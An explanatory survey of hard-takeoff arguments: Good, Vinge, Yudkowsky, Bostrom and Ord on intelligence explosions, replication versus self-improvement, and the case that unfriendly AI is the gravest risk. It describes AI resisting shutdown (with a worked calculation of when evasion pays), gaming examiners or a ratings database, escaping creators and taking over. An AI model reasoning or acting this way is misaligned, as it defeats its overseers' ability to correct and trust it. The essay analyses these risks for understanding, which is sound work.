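# Hard takeoff through unfriendly AI, nanotechnology or biotechnology, and the threat each poses to a safe transition

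## What a hard takeoff is, and what a safe transition would be

A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence within minutes to months, too fast for people to correct mistakes on the way. Superintelligence means a mind, or a system of minds, far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A soft takeoff is the same rise over years or decades.

Most writers on the subject expect artificial intelligence (AI) to drive such a rise, though some have looked instead to computer emulations of human brains or to people with enhanced intelligence. They discuss molecular nanotechnology and biotechnology mainly as possible causes of a disaster that could strike first. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed kind of manufacturing that would place atoms precisely, possibly using machines that build copies of themselves. Biotechnology could produce engineered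 organisms that spread out of control. Arguments about which of these technologies most threatens humanity took shape around 2000, and they depend on terms that writers use in different senses.

### The intelligence explosion and the singularity

The founding argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it "is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

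That argument starts from a machine already beyond every human, so Good also had to explain how engineers could get there from human level. He thought it "fairly probable" that if they could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the money would produce an ultraintelligent one. Three years earlier, Good (1962) had similarly guessed that engineers who could match the latent intelligence of a small lizard could match a baby's at many times the expense, and for a small percentage more could reach "the baby Newton and better". They would then teach the machine about its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected giant strides every month on some of the most pressing problems of science, including medicine.

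Alan Turing had drawn a similar conclusion in 1951. He wrote, in a passage reproduced in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Neither Turing's argument nor Good's establishes how fast this would happen. Good's argument also requires each improvement to make the next one achievable, and much of the later dispute about hard takeoff concerns that condition.

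The word "singularity" entered this debate through Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used it for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, whether through computers, networks, human-computer interfaces or biology. He noted that John von Neumann had used the word earlier, in a remark about ever-accelerating technology, but thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge argued by analogy that the change would be fast. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, while humans can test possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests much faster still would have roughly the same advantage over humans that humans have over animals. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that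 had not ended as of late 2026.

He was much less definite about the aftermath. He asked what happens "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first such mind appears, and admitted he could offer only analogies. He did expect the triggering event to surprise people, perhaps even the researchers who caused it.

### How fast counts as hard

An intelligence explosion need not be a hard takeoff. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define the explosion as a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far more capable than biological humanity as a whole. A chain that took fifteen years would still fit this definition, but it would be a soft takeoff.

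Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the narrower term a strict meaning. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined a hard takeoff as a mind's passage from prehuman or human-equivalent intelligence to strong transhumanity or superintelligence "over the course of days or hours". The philosopher Nick Bostrom later dropped "hard" and "soft" for a scale with three steps. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. (Weeks fall in the gap.)

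Other writers allow a hard takeoff to last longer. The *AI takeoff* entry on the LessWrong Wiki, written by members of the online forum where much of this debate took place, puts a hard takeoff at "minutes, days, or months" and a soft one at years or decades. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also count months, weeks or days as fast. A six-month takeoff is therefore hard by the wiki's definition, moderate by Bostrom's, and outside Yudkowsky's.

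Definitions of a takeoff also differ on when it ends. For Bostrom, it ends when a system's intelligence vastly exceeds that of all present-day humanity combined. For Cotton-Barratt and Ord, it ends when an AI far exceeds people in almost all areas, or when AI does almost all economically productive work. Two observers using different definitions could therefore report different durations for the same events.

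Some critics of Bostrom object to measuring takeoff in calendar time at all. They would rather measure it by how much safety work could be done during it, since people want to know whether they would have time to make the systems safe. That is harder to estimate and has no agreed unit. But it explains why months are a sensible upper limit for a "hard" takeoff, because the limit reflects how long laboratories and governments need to find a serious fault and act on it.

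### Speed, discontinuity and a runaway leader

People who argue about takeoff often treat three separate claims as one: that AI's rise will be quick, that it will break sharply with earlier progress, and that one project will get far ahead of all the others. The traditional hard-takeoff scenario, nicknamed "foom", includes all three. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a compilation of the rival usages, describes it as a single AI quickly becoming so competent that the rest of the world cannot control it. The usual mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and then uses the better design to make further improvements. Yudkowsky later suggested that a hard takeoff did not strictly need this mechanism.

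Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, measures a discontinuity by how many years of past progress would have produced the same improvement. If a score has risen by one point a year and a new system adds ten points at once, that is a ten-year discontinuity. This measure doesn't show how long further progress will take, and the score might then stay the same for thirty years. Progress can also be fast without being discontinuous. If ability doubles every week, and forecasters predicted exactly that, it grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks without any discontinuity.

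The economist Robin Hanson rejected the third claim, about one project pulling ahead, in his long debate with Yudkowsky. He did not expect any project, or even a small set of projects, to outstrip the rest of the world. People often call his position "slow takeoff", which is misleading, because he has also argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double within months.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines a slow takeoff differently, as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times the world economy's current rate. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would therefore be an upheaval, though it would come with some warning.

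These distinctions affect how people could respond. A discontinuity catches them unprepared, but they may have years to respond if the rise then slows. A fast rise shared by many projects leaves little time, though no single AI can ignore its rivals. Rivalry might not protect humans, however. A commenter on the same compilation argued that competing AIs could absorb the available resources and leave little for humans. Evidence for one of the three claims is weak evidence for the other two, and much confusion comes from treating a sudden jump on some test as proof that a single machine will soon overtake the rest of the world.

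### Friendly and unfriendly AI

A hard takeoff could produce an AI that is good for people or one that is bad for them. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI", with a capital F, for systems that can make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. The term describes how the AI behaves, not how engineers would achieve that behaviour, and he did not mean that they should copy the human instinct for friendship. A Friendly AI has to stay Friendly after it has improved itself. Yudkowsky also ruled out any solution that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such a solution might work for a while but would fail completely in the long run.

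Unfriendly AI is AI whose goals lead it to harm people, whether or not anyone meant it to. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organisation was then called, expected the danger to come from indifference rather than the hostility the name suggests. They reasoned that people need scarce resources that an AI might put to other uses. In one standard example, which Yudkowsky recalled hearing from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine is told to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, and turns the whole solar system into computing hardware to do it.

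Researchers now usually speak of "aligned" and "misaligned" AI rather than "Friendly" and "unfriendly" AI, but the newer terms are looser. Some people call a system aligned if it does what its developers or users intend. Such a system could still harm everyone else, in which case it would not be Friendly in Yudkowsky's sense.

### A safe transition and the two ways to lose it

In a safe transition, superintelligence arrives and humanity survives, still able to shape what follows. Survival alone is not enough, because people might live through the transition and have no further say in anything. Vinge thought physical extinction was possible but might not be the most frightening outcome. He pointed to the ways people treat animals, and imagined minds of roughly human ability serving as specialised parts inside larger machines. Good had also mentioned that the human race might become "redundant".

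Humanity can miss a safe transition in two ways. A disaster may kill people or wreck civilisation before anyone builds a superintelligence, or superintelligence may arrive and turn out badly.

Good's paper already contains both possibilities. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on the *early* construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which implies that delay is dangerous, and he hoped such machines would help with the problems "created by microbes and men". But he also acknowledged the opposite danger, both in his proviso about docility and when he tried to estimate the invention's monetary value. He started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, and remarked in passing that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that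 the value could be negative.

Yudkowsky described a race between technologies that make it easier to destroy the world and technologies that make it possible to go beyond the human. He wrote that survival in the long run depends on which come first, and he called nanotechnology the "deadline" for AI. People therefore have a reason to hurry towards superintelligence if they mainly fear an earlier disaster, but a reason to wait if they mainly fear the superintelligence.

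A hard takeoff is relevant mainly to the second loss, but is not itself that loss, since a Friendly AI could also go through one. Yudkowsky illustrated his own term with the sentence "The first AI to undergo a hard takeoff had better be a Friendly AI." An engineered plague could occur without a takeoff.

### Why speed matters

Engineers commonly make a technology safe by using it, watching it fail and fixing the fault before the next version. A hard takeoff leaves no time for this. Bostrom wrote that in a fast takeoff "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." In a slow takeoff, according to a textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, developers who find a problem with their safety methods can adjust them before AI becomes much more powerful, and governments have time to coordinate.

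Yudkowsky recognized this difficulty in 2001, noting that a failure of Friendliness might not be recoverable. He proposed a rule of "controlled ascent", under which an AI would pause or slow down if its self-improvement outran its programmers' guidance. Programmers would have to build in the rule before the ascent began, and it would work only if the AI followed it. He also expected that near-human AI, which people could deal with as an equal, would exist very briefly in a hard takeoff, if at all. If so, researchers would have only weaker systems to learn from before they faced one too strong for them to correct.

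Speed also threatens the second half of a safe transition, which is shaping what follows. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists decisions that would have to be made even if superintelligence were aligned, such as what rights digital beings should have and who should own resources beyond Earth. Human institutions take years to settle much smaller questions.

Suppose an AI's training has rewarded work that looks right to examiners, whether or not it is right, and its developers have missed this fault. In a three-day takeoff, the AI reaches human level on a Friday evening. On Saturday an engineer notices an odd result, but she would need two weeks to trace the cause. By Monday evening the AI is superintelligent, and much better at making its work look right than examiners are at checking it. Vinge argued that nobody could keep such a mind confined, and imagined one that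 thought a million times faster than its keepers. At that speed, an AI would do about eight thousand years of thinking in three days.

Over ten years, developers have time to notice the same fault. Suppose they release a new version each year, and the third gives confident false answers in a hospital. Outsiders reproduce the failure, and the developers change the training before releasing the fourth, which is only somewhat more capable than a system they have already studied. They may still fail to fix the fault. A tendency to look good to examiners is hard to catch at any speed, and a company with competitors close behind may release the fourth version unrepaired. A slow takeoff also creates other problems. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* raises the prospect that AI will replace large amounts of intellectual work, and mass unemployment has often led to unrest.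 Somebody could also release an engineered plague at any time during those ten years.

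## The kinds of fast-takeoff scenario

Writers have sorted these scenarios by different criteria, so their lists don't match. Vinge and Bostrom listed ways of reaching superintelligence. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, listed ways AI could end civilisation. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates the feedback loops that could drive AI progress. Only Turchin and Denkenberger's list has a place for an engineered plague that involves no AI, among the disasters that AI was not there to prevent.

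### Routes to superintelligence

In 1993, Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, networks together with their users, human-computer interfaces and biology. The first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and its steady improvement was his main reason for expecting superhuman intelligence by 2030. He called the network and interface routes "intelligence amplification" and thought they were very likely easier than AI, because human brains already solve the hardest problems. The internet was progressing fastest of the projects he listed, and he thought it might bring on the singularity first.

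Vinge also distinguished two kinds of mind that a route might lead to. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind that runs much faster. "Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind, and he doubted that speed alone would produce one. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. An emulated brain on fast hardware would be weakly superhuman from the start, but would become strongly superhuman only if somebody worked out how to rewire it.

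Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes five paths to superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of discussion notes on the book, lists as artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. According to *SRG 4*, the next instalment of the notes, Bostrom thought brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to produce superintelligence. Implants carry substantial health risks, it is hard to get data into the brain better than the eyes and ears already do, and faster input would probably run into other bottlenecks in the brain. People also could not easily download knowledge from one brain to another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way. He thought genetic methods were more promising, and that they might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever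 lived.

Most of these paths can also lead to others. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a diagram of the same chapter, has arrows from enhanced humans and better organisations to AI and brain emulation. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom explained that smarter people would make faster progress in computer science, so with human enhancement, machines would overtake humans sooner. He also expected attempts at brain emulation to contribute to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying a particular brain.

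Bostrom thought the number of paths was a reason to be confident that one of them will succeed. A commenter on *SRG 4* objected that there are few paths and that they are not independent. I think the objection would be weaker if enhancement alone could produce strong superintelligence, but Bostrom expected it to produce only a weak form. So if machine intelligence turned out to be infeasible, most of the paths would fall short of strong superintelligence.

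Bostrom further divided AI by how well its builders would understand it. He preferred a mathematical approach, in which programmers work from first principles and might prove theorems about how the system will behave as it grows more intelligent. He thought neuromorphic AI and brute computing force were less desirable, because either could succeed while its builders only partly understood what they had made. Companies in 2026 train their systems on enormous amounts of hardware and cannot fully explain the results, so their approach is much closer to those two than to the mathematical one.

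### Catastrophes and feedback loops

Turchin and Denkenberger sorted AI catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by who or what causes them. The AI's power indicates how much time remains to prepare, and the cause indicates whether preventive measures should target scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself.

Their scale of power has three levels. Narrow AI may be superhuman in one domain but cannot improve itself. At this level, terrorists might use AI in dangerous biotechnology or release billions of tiny AI-controlled robots, or a computer virus containing some AI might turn household and military robots against people. Young AI is slightly more capable than most humans, has begun to improve itself, and still has to fight for its survival. It might cause a catastrophe to escape from its creators. Mature AI has already taken over the world. This level includes machines that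 pursue a badly chosen goal without limit, cold wars between two AIs, and an AI that breaks down after everyone depends on it.

Most narrow-AI disasters involve no takeoff. Turchin and Denkenberger warned that methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not help against these disasters, because narrow AI depends mainly on the people who use it. They expected the danger to peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one or more AIs reach global power. In a hard takeoff, that period might last only weeks.

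Their classification is more useful for the range of scenarios it covers than for its forecasts. They identified several dozen scenarios but left the relative probability of each to future work, so the length of the list is not evidence that any of them is likely. Their dates are also out of date, because they relied on a 2017 survey in which researchers expected AI to outperform humans at every task in 45 years, though about a tenth expected human-level AI as early as 2023.

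Forethought's three types concern growth. In the first, a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve the programs and training methods behind their successors while using existing chips. In the second, they also improve chip technology. In the third, they also expand chip production, which means building factories and supplying them with power. Each addition involves slower steps, since a new training method can spread through a company in weeks but a chip factory takes years to build.

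80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives rough figures for two of these loops. The software loop could unfold over months, in a world that otherwise looked much like today's. Chip output doubles roughly every year, so if the available chips could run 270 million AIs one year, those available the next year could run about 540 million. The incentive to build chips would be strong, because a chip that costs $2 an hour to run might earn $20 or even $200 an hour if it did the work of a skilled office employee.

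That example contains two kinds of growth, in the number of AIs and in their intelligence. Doubling the number of AIs doubles the labour without necessarily making any of them cleverer. Their intelligence grows only if people or AIs use the extra computing power to train better ones.

### Three questions to ask of every scenario

A comparison of fast takeoffs through AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology has to cover what is growing, how long each cycle takes, and how humanity would lose its safe transition. Intelligence, the number of copies and economic output can all grow, sometimes together. Cycle time is how long one round of copying or improvement takes before the next round can use its result. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the "generation time" and illustrates it with audio feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres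 apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone, so the feedback grows in steps of that length.

| Scenario | What grows | Cycle time | How the safe transition would be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly AI | Intelligence, with copies and output | Seconds to decades, depending on what the AI improves; may shorten | Superintelligence arrives with goals that harm people |
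| Friendly AI | Intelligence, with copies and output | Seconds to decades; may shorten | It would not be, unless the AI's friendliness has a hidden flaw |
| AI that obeys a malicious owner | Intelligence, with copies and output | Seconds to decades; may shorten | The owner uses the AI to harm or rule everyone else |
| Brain emulation | Speed and copies first, perhaps intelligence later | Very short for copying; unknown for improving the mind | Emulations or their owners seize control, or the research leads to unfriendly AI |
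| Genetic enhancement | Intelligence | Roughly a human generation | Enhanced researchers build unfriendly AI sooner, or an enhanced elite takes power |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Intelligence, if anything | Probably years for each round of devices and trials | Better-equipped researchers build unfriendly AI sooner |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Copies and output | The time one machine needs to build another; roughly fixed by its design | Replicators or new weapons cause a disaster before superintelligence arrives |
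| Engineered organisms | Copies | Minutes to hours for bacteria; typically days from one infection to the next | A plague causes a disaster before superintelligence arrives |

The first three scenarios differ only in the last column. One cannot infer an AI's goals from how fast it improves, and a malicious owner's AI might improve as fast as a Friendly one. Turchin and Denkenberger put the malicious owner's AI in a separate category, "AI aligned with malevolent humans", which is easy to overlook when thinking only of machines that escape control.

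Ord gives a range of cycle times for improving AI. An AI might redesign its scaffold, the ordinary software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Designing a better pretraining process, the first and largest stage of a model's training, takes months. Engineers might need decades to replace the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The fast cycles are the least powerful because a scaffold is only a small part of the system. If an unchanged model repeatedly redesigned its own scaffold, Ord would expect some improvement and then a halt.

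Genetic enhancement is very unlikely to produce a hard takeoff by itself. Iterated embryo selection, a proposed technique, would fit many rounds of selection into one human generation, so the first jump in ability might be large. But the children would have to grow up before they could work on the next jump. Brain-computer interfaces have a shorter improvement cycle, but surgery and clinical trials take years, and Bostrom's doubts about bottlenecks in the brain apply to every round.

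Nanomachines that copy themselves could also build goods, and enthusiasts often picture nanofactories that make almost anything cheaply. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI* warns that the world might instead get nano-weapons without nanofactories, much as it acquired enough nuclear weapons to destroy itself but got little of the clean energy that nuclear power could have provided.

Networks and organisations, which appear on both Vinge's list and Bostrom's, are harder to place. In the discussion of *SRG 4*, one reader thought organisations probably couldn't become much more intelligent than they already are. Another answered that a team of people with better and better AI has no upper limit. The reply was that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. That seems right to me for the purpose of classification. If the people in an organisation stay the same while its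 software improves, the software determines how fast it grows, so the case belongs with AI.

### Replication and self-improvement

Bacteria and AI could both multiply quickly, but an AI's successors might also be better at making successors, whereas a bacterium's descendants are no more capable than it was and divide no faster.

Mathematicians describe the simplest kind of replication with the equation dA/dt = kA, where A is the size of the population, dA/dt is the rate at which it grows, and k is the birth rate minus the death rate. The population grows exponentially, taking as long to double from one million to two million as from one to two. A few dozen doublings can be enough for a catastrophe, so a replicator could spread fast and kill a great many people without any change in its doubling time. This process does not lead towards superintelligence. Evolution might alter an organism as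 it spread, but natural selection would favour the variants that spread best, which need not be more intelligent.

Now let A stand for the ability of an AI that does its own research, and suppose that doubling its ability quadruples its rate of progress. The equation becomes dA/dt = kA². Starting from A₀, its solution is

A(t) = A₀ / (1 − kA₀t),

which rises without limit as t approaches 1/(kA₀). The first doubling uses up half of that time, the second a quarter, and the third an eighth. Ord calls this "singular growth", because the curve reaches a mathematical singularity at a definite date. He doubts that anyone in the field expects ability really to become infinite. They expect the model to fit for a while and then to break down, perhaps after an enormous rise.

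Equations of this kind treat improvement as continuous, so they leave out the time each cycle takes. Ord showed that including it makes a large difference. If every cycle takes the same time, only finitely many fit before any given date, and each can add only a finite amount. Growth may then be extremely fast, but it cannot reach infinity in a finite time. The same is true if the cycle time shrinks towards some minimum above zero. Even a cycle time that approaches zero may shrink too slowly to allow infinite growth in a finite time. For example, if the cycles last one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length still exceeds any limit.

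Ord proved that growth is singular if and only if the lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite time and their gains add up to infinity. The gains can shrink from one cycle to the next, provided that their total has no limit. An AI with modest gains could therefore reach a singularity if its cycles shortened quickly enough, but an AI whose cycles stayed the same length could not, however large its gains.

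This is also why cycle time is a better way to sort the scenarios than the more familiar doubling time. Doubling time combines how long a cycle takes with how much it achieves, and only the cycle's length can produce a singularity. For example, a loop that doubles its input in one second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples its input in two seconds.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published a simple model of shrinking cycles in 1985, which Ord retells. In it, AI researchers run on computers, and their work doubles the speed of computers in two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to four years, at which point the model gives infinite speed.

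In reality, factories would set a minimum doubling time, which would prevent a singularity but still allow explosive growth. Suppose that they could never bring out a new generation of chips in less than three months. The first four doublings would then take two years, one year, six months and three months, and every later one would take three months. After ten years the computers would be more than 500 million times as fast as at the start, compared with 32 times as fast if the doubling time had stayed at two years.

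Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion could well pass through stages of this kind. Ability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, cycles shorten and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the cycles cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and it finally levels off. The ceiling might be well below perfect intelligence, because the available chips, algorithms or training data could limit progress first. An explosion would not need this unusual shape to be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

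Copying and self-improvement are not always separate, however. Ord cites work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that human population growth has sped up substantially over the last million years, roughly in proportion to the number of people alive. More people have more ideas, and better technology supports more people. Some recent models of AI have the same structure. They assume that AI researchers are no cleverer than human ones but can find ways to run more researchers on the same chips. The extra researchers then find ways to run still more. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" because the models include no measure of intelligence. Copies can therefore produce accelerating growth if, unlike bacteria, they can do research.

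Intelligence does not guarantee acceleration either. One reader of *SRG 4* rewrote Good's argument with an "ultraintelligent person" in place of the machine and asked whether it still worked. Another replied that an ultraintelligent wasp might far surpass every other wasp and still be unable to build a simple computer, let alone a greater intelligence. Similarly, an AI that surpasses every human would accelerate progress only if it were good enough at research to overcome whatever makes the next improvement hard, and Good's definition does not by itself show that it would be.

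### Whether there could be a "non-AI singularity"

A "non-AI singularity" may mean superhuman intelligence that arrives by another route, such as genetic enhancement. It may also mean an upheaval from nanotechnology or biotechnology without any increase in intelligence. Vinge had no objection to the first meaning, since he listed biology among the routes himself. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) wrote that people might "create (or become)" creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension.

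Vinge would not call an upheaval without greater-than-human intelligence a Singularity. He considered superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity", and thought that without it the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In that world, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Products would be dazzling, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably see this as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. Vinge took this last idea from the biologist Gunther Stent, who had predicted that progress would end but allowed that transhuman intelligence would upset his prediction.

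Replication differs from self-improvement. A nanofactory could turn out more goods, including more nanofactories, but humans would still have to design everything it made, so new ideas would arrive at a human pace however quickly the factories multiplied. J. Storrs Hall, who has also written on nanotechnology, likewise defines the singularity in terms of intelligence. In *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* (2006), he concedes that the word means different things to different people, but for him the singularity comes when intelligences much greater than ours control so many essential processes that humans can't predict what happens next.

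Others use "singularity" for accelerating technology in general. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) attacked the idea in this broad form, as exponential technological growth followed to its logical conclusion. His examples included superintelligent organisms, as well as medical nanorobots in the bloodstream and direct communication between minds. The broad usage has some merit. If molecular manufacturing destroyed most industries within a year, the people who lived through it might not care whether any new mind had been involved. Vinge gave only a parenthetical remark on why they would fail to absorb the new riches.

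But the broad usage invites people to expect that nanotechnology would accelerate itself as an intelligence explosion might, and a replicator with a fixed cycle would not. The mathematical meaning of "singularity" is stricter still. Exponential growth has no singularity, so neither a plague nor a steady boom in nanofactories would qualify, and on Ord's analysis an AI takeoff probably wouldn't either. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that the world was already in the singularity, but he described it as part of a single exponential curve, which has no singularity in the mathematical sense.

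Vinge distinguishes the singularity from the disasters that might prevent it. In his 2010 notes, he still considered the singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic outcome" for the fairly near future. A nanotechnological war or an engineered plague would be a catastrophic alternative to the singularity, however quickly it spread.

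## The view that unfriendly AI is the main threat

In the best-known account of the danger, somebody builds a superintelligence before anyone knows how to give it the right goals, and people get no chance to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky has warned of this since 2001. Muehlhauser and Salamon made the case to an academic audience in 2012, and Bostrom argued it at book length in *Superintelligence*. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated it for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

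These writers have not always ranked AI first. Yudkowsky noted in 2001 that Bostrom had ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" as the fourth most probable of eleven ways humanity might suddenly go extinct. Bostrom (2009) still mentioned designer viruses and nanotechnological weapons alongside superintelligent machines as the gravest risks of the century. The case for ranking AI first depends on what a superintelligence with the wrong goals would do and how easily developers could produce one.

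On this view, an AI becomes able to improve its own design and ends up far more capable than people, with goals that differ from those its developers intended. Whatever its goals are, resources and continued existence help it achieve them, so it secures both at people's expense. By then it is too far ahead of every rival for anyone to stop it or make a second attempt.

The conclusion depends on all five links. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, all five would hold only about a third of the time. Yudkowsky himself warned, in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that every added detail makes a story less probable, though people often judge the more detailed story more likely. But a one-in-three chance of extinction would still be appalling. Anyone who dismisses the danger has to show that some link has a much lower chance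 of holding than 80 per cent.

### An AI that can improve itself

People have accumulated knowledge for thousands of years, but the design of their brains has stayed much the same. An AI could rewrite its own code, including the parts that do the rewriting. Yudkowsky thought this might produce a huge jump in intelligence once it passed some threshold. Whether such improvement would become a runaway process is a separate dispute, and Yudkowsky (2013) treated the returns on reinvested intelligence as an open question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The later steps of the argument require only that AI ends up far ahead of people, by whatever means.

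A weak form of self-improvement already exists. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. They still fail at some research tasks that experienced people can complete.

### Goals that do not come out right

According to Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a machine might understand human ethics perfectly and have no motivation to follow it. The thesis contradicts the hope of some optimists that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is good and then do it.

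Yudkowsky also cautioned against assuming that a powerful AI would do something because it could. He called this mistake the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy", after the example of concluding that a machine able to bake city-sized cheesecakes must fill the future with them. The caution applies to pessimists as well. They cannot show that a superintelligence would harm anyone from its power alone, and must also explain why its goals would be wrong.

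Yudkowsky (2012), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two ways in which this could happen. In a philosophical failure, developers choose the wrong target. In a technical failure, they choose a good target but wrongly assume that a system which works where they tested it will work elsewhere. He illustrates technical failure with an old story about a neural network trained to recognise photographs of tanks. In the usual version, the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network learned to recognise the weather instead. Yudkowsky could find no first-hand report and concedes that the story might be apocryphal, but engineers who build neural networks do have to guard against this type of failure.

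The same thing could happen to goals. Suppose a company trains a customer-service AI by rewarding it when customers give high ratings. The AI might learn the goal of helping customers or the goal of getting high ratings. Both goals lead to nearly the same behaviour during training, so the company couldn't tell which one it had produced by watching the AI work. They lead to different behaviour when the AI gets an opportunity it never had in training, such as access to the database where the ratings are stored.

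Developers could catch the error if they could read an AI's goals directly. In 2008 Yudkowsky complained that neural networks were opaque, and he described a "nightmare scenario" in which the field had mature, powerful and public techniques that could produce AI but not Friendly AI. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks. Soares and Yudkowsky stress that developers grow such systems more than they build them, because training adjusts an enormous quantity of numbers until the outputs are good, without anyone writing down a goal.

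Yudkowsky used to be more hopeful about making AI Friendly. In 2001 he expected that even a project racing for the singularity would spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on making it Friendly. He was picturing programmers who understood their design in detail. By 2008 he was calling the task "a technical challenge of extreme difficulty".

### Why almost any goal would do harm

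A wrong goal can sound harmless. Bostrom argues that a few intermediate aims are useful for nearly every final goal, including staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. This is called "instrumental convergence". An AI could resist being switched off even without a survival instinct, because being switched off would stop it from finishing its work.

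In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that humans abuse power because evolution favoured ancestors who did so, and that there was no reason to expect the same of minds in general. He thought an indifferent AI would be dangerous even without a love of power, writing in 2008 that "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else."

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the reasoning works. Suppose an AI has a 20 per cent chance of achieving its goal if it accepts being shut down, because its work so far may be enough, and a 90 per cent chance if it stays on. It could try to evade the shutdown. If the attempt fails, people shut it down anyway and undo some of its work, which leaves a 10 per cent chance. Let *s* be the probability that the attempt succeeds. Trying is then worth

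0.9*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*) = 0.1 + 0.8*s*,

which is more than 0.2 whenever *s* is greater than one in eight. If the AI is too weak to have that much chance, it cooperates. If it later grows stronger, it resists, although its goal has stayed exactly the same.

The calculation assumes an AI that makes plans, pursues results in the world and gives no weight to its developers' permission. An AI whose only aim was to finish a small job and stop would have much less to gain. Bostrom replies that even a modest goal may have no natural stopping point. A machine whose goal is to make exactly a million paperclips can never be completely certain it has counted correctly, and might go on acquiring resources to check.

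That reply is strongest for a machine that pursues certainty whatever the consequences, and developers might avoid building one. They might also produce an AI that values being open to correction. The argument allows for this, but it implies that developers would have to instil that value, since an AI would not acquire it merely by becoming better at pursuing something else.

### A lead that nobody can close

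People could survive one unfriendly AI if they or other AIs could stop it. Yudkowsky therefore paid much attention to what he called the "first-mover effect", in which the outcome depends mainly on whichever mind first passes some threshold. This effect requires the first AI past the threshold to be able to wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly, and to protect humanity from later AIs if it is Friendly. Bostrom calls a lead of this size a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning one big enough to let its holder dominate the world.

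The lead need not be long. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI works out how proteins fold three days before its rival and obtains nanotechnology six hours before it, which is enough time to disable the rival's research. He also pointed to humans, who came to dominate the planet because they crossed certain thresholds a little before their close relatives could.

This link is strong in a hard takeoff and weak in a soft one, which may explain why people disagree about it. Chan and colleagues cite a finding from May 2026 that open AI models, which anybody can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. If the rise to superintelligence takes three weeks, a leader with a four-month lead finishes before the followers begin. If it takes ten years, four months is only a thirtieth of that time, and the followers can see roughly what is coming.

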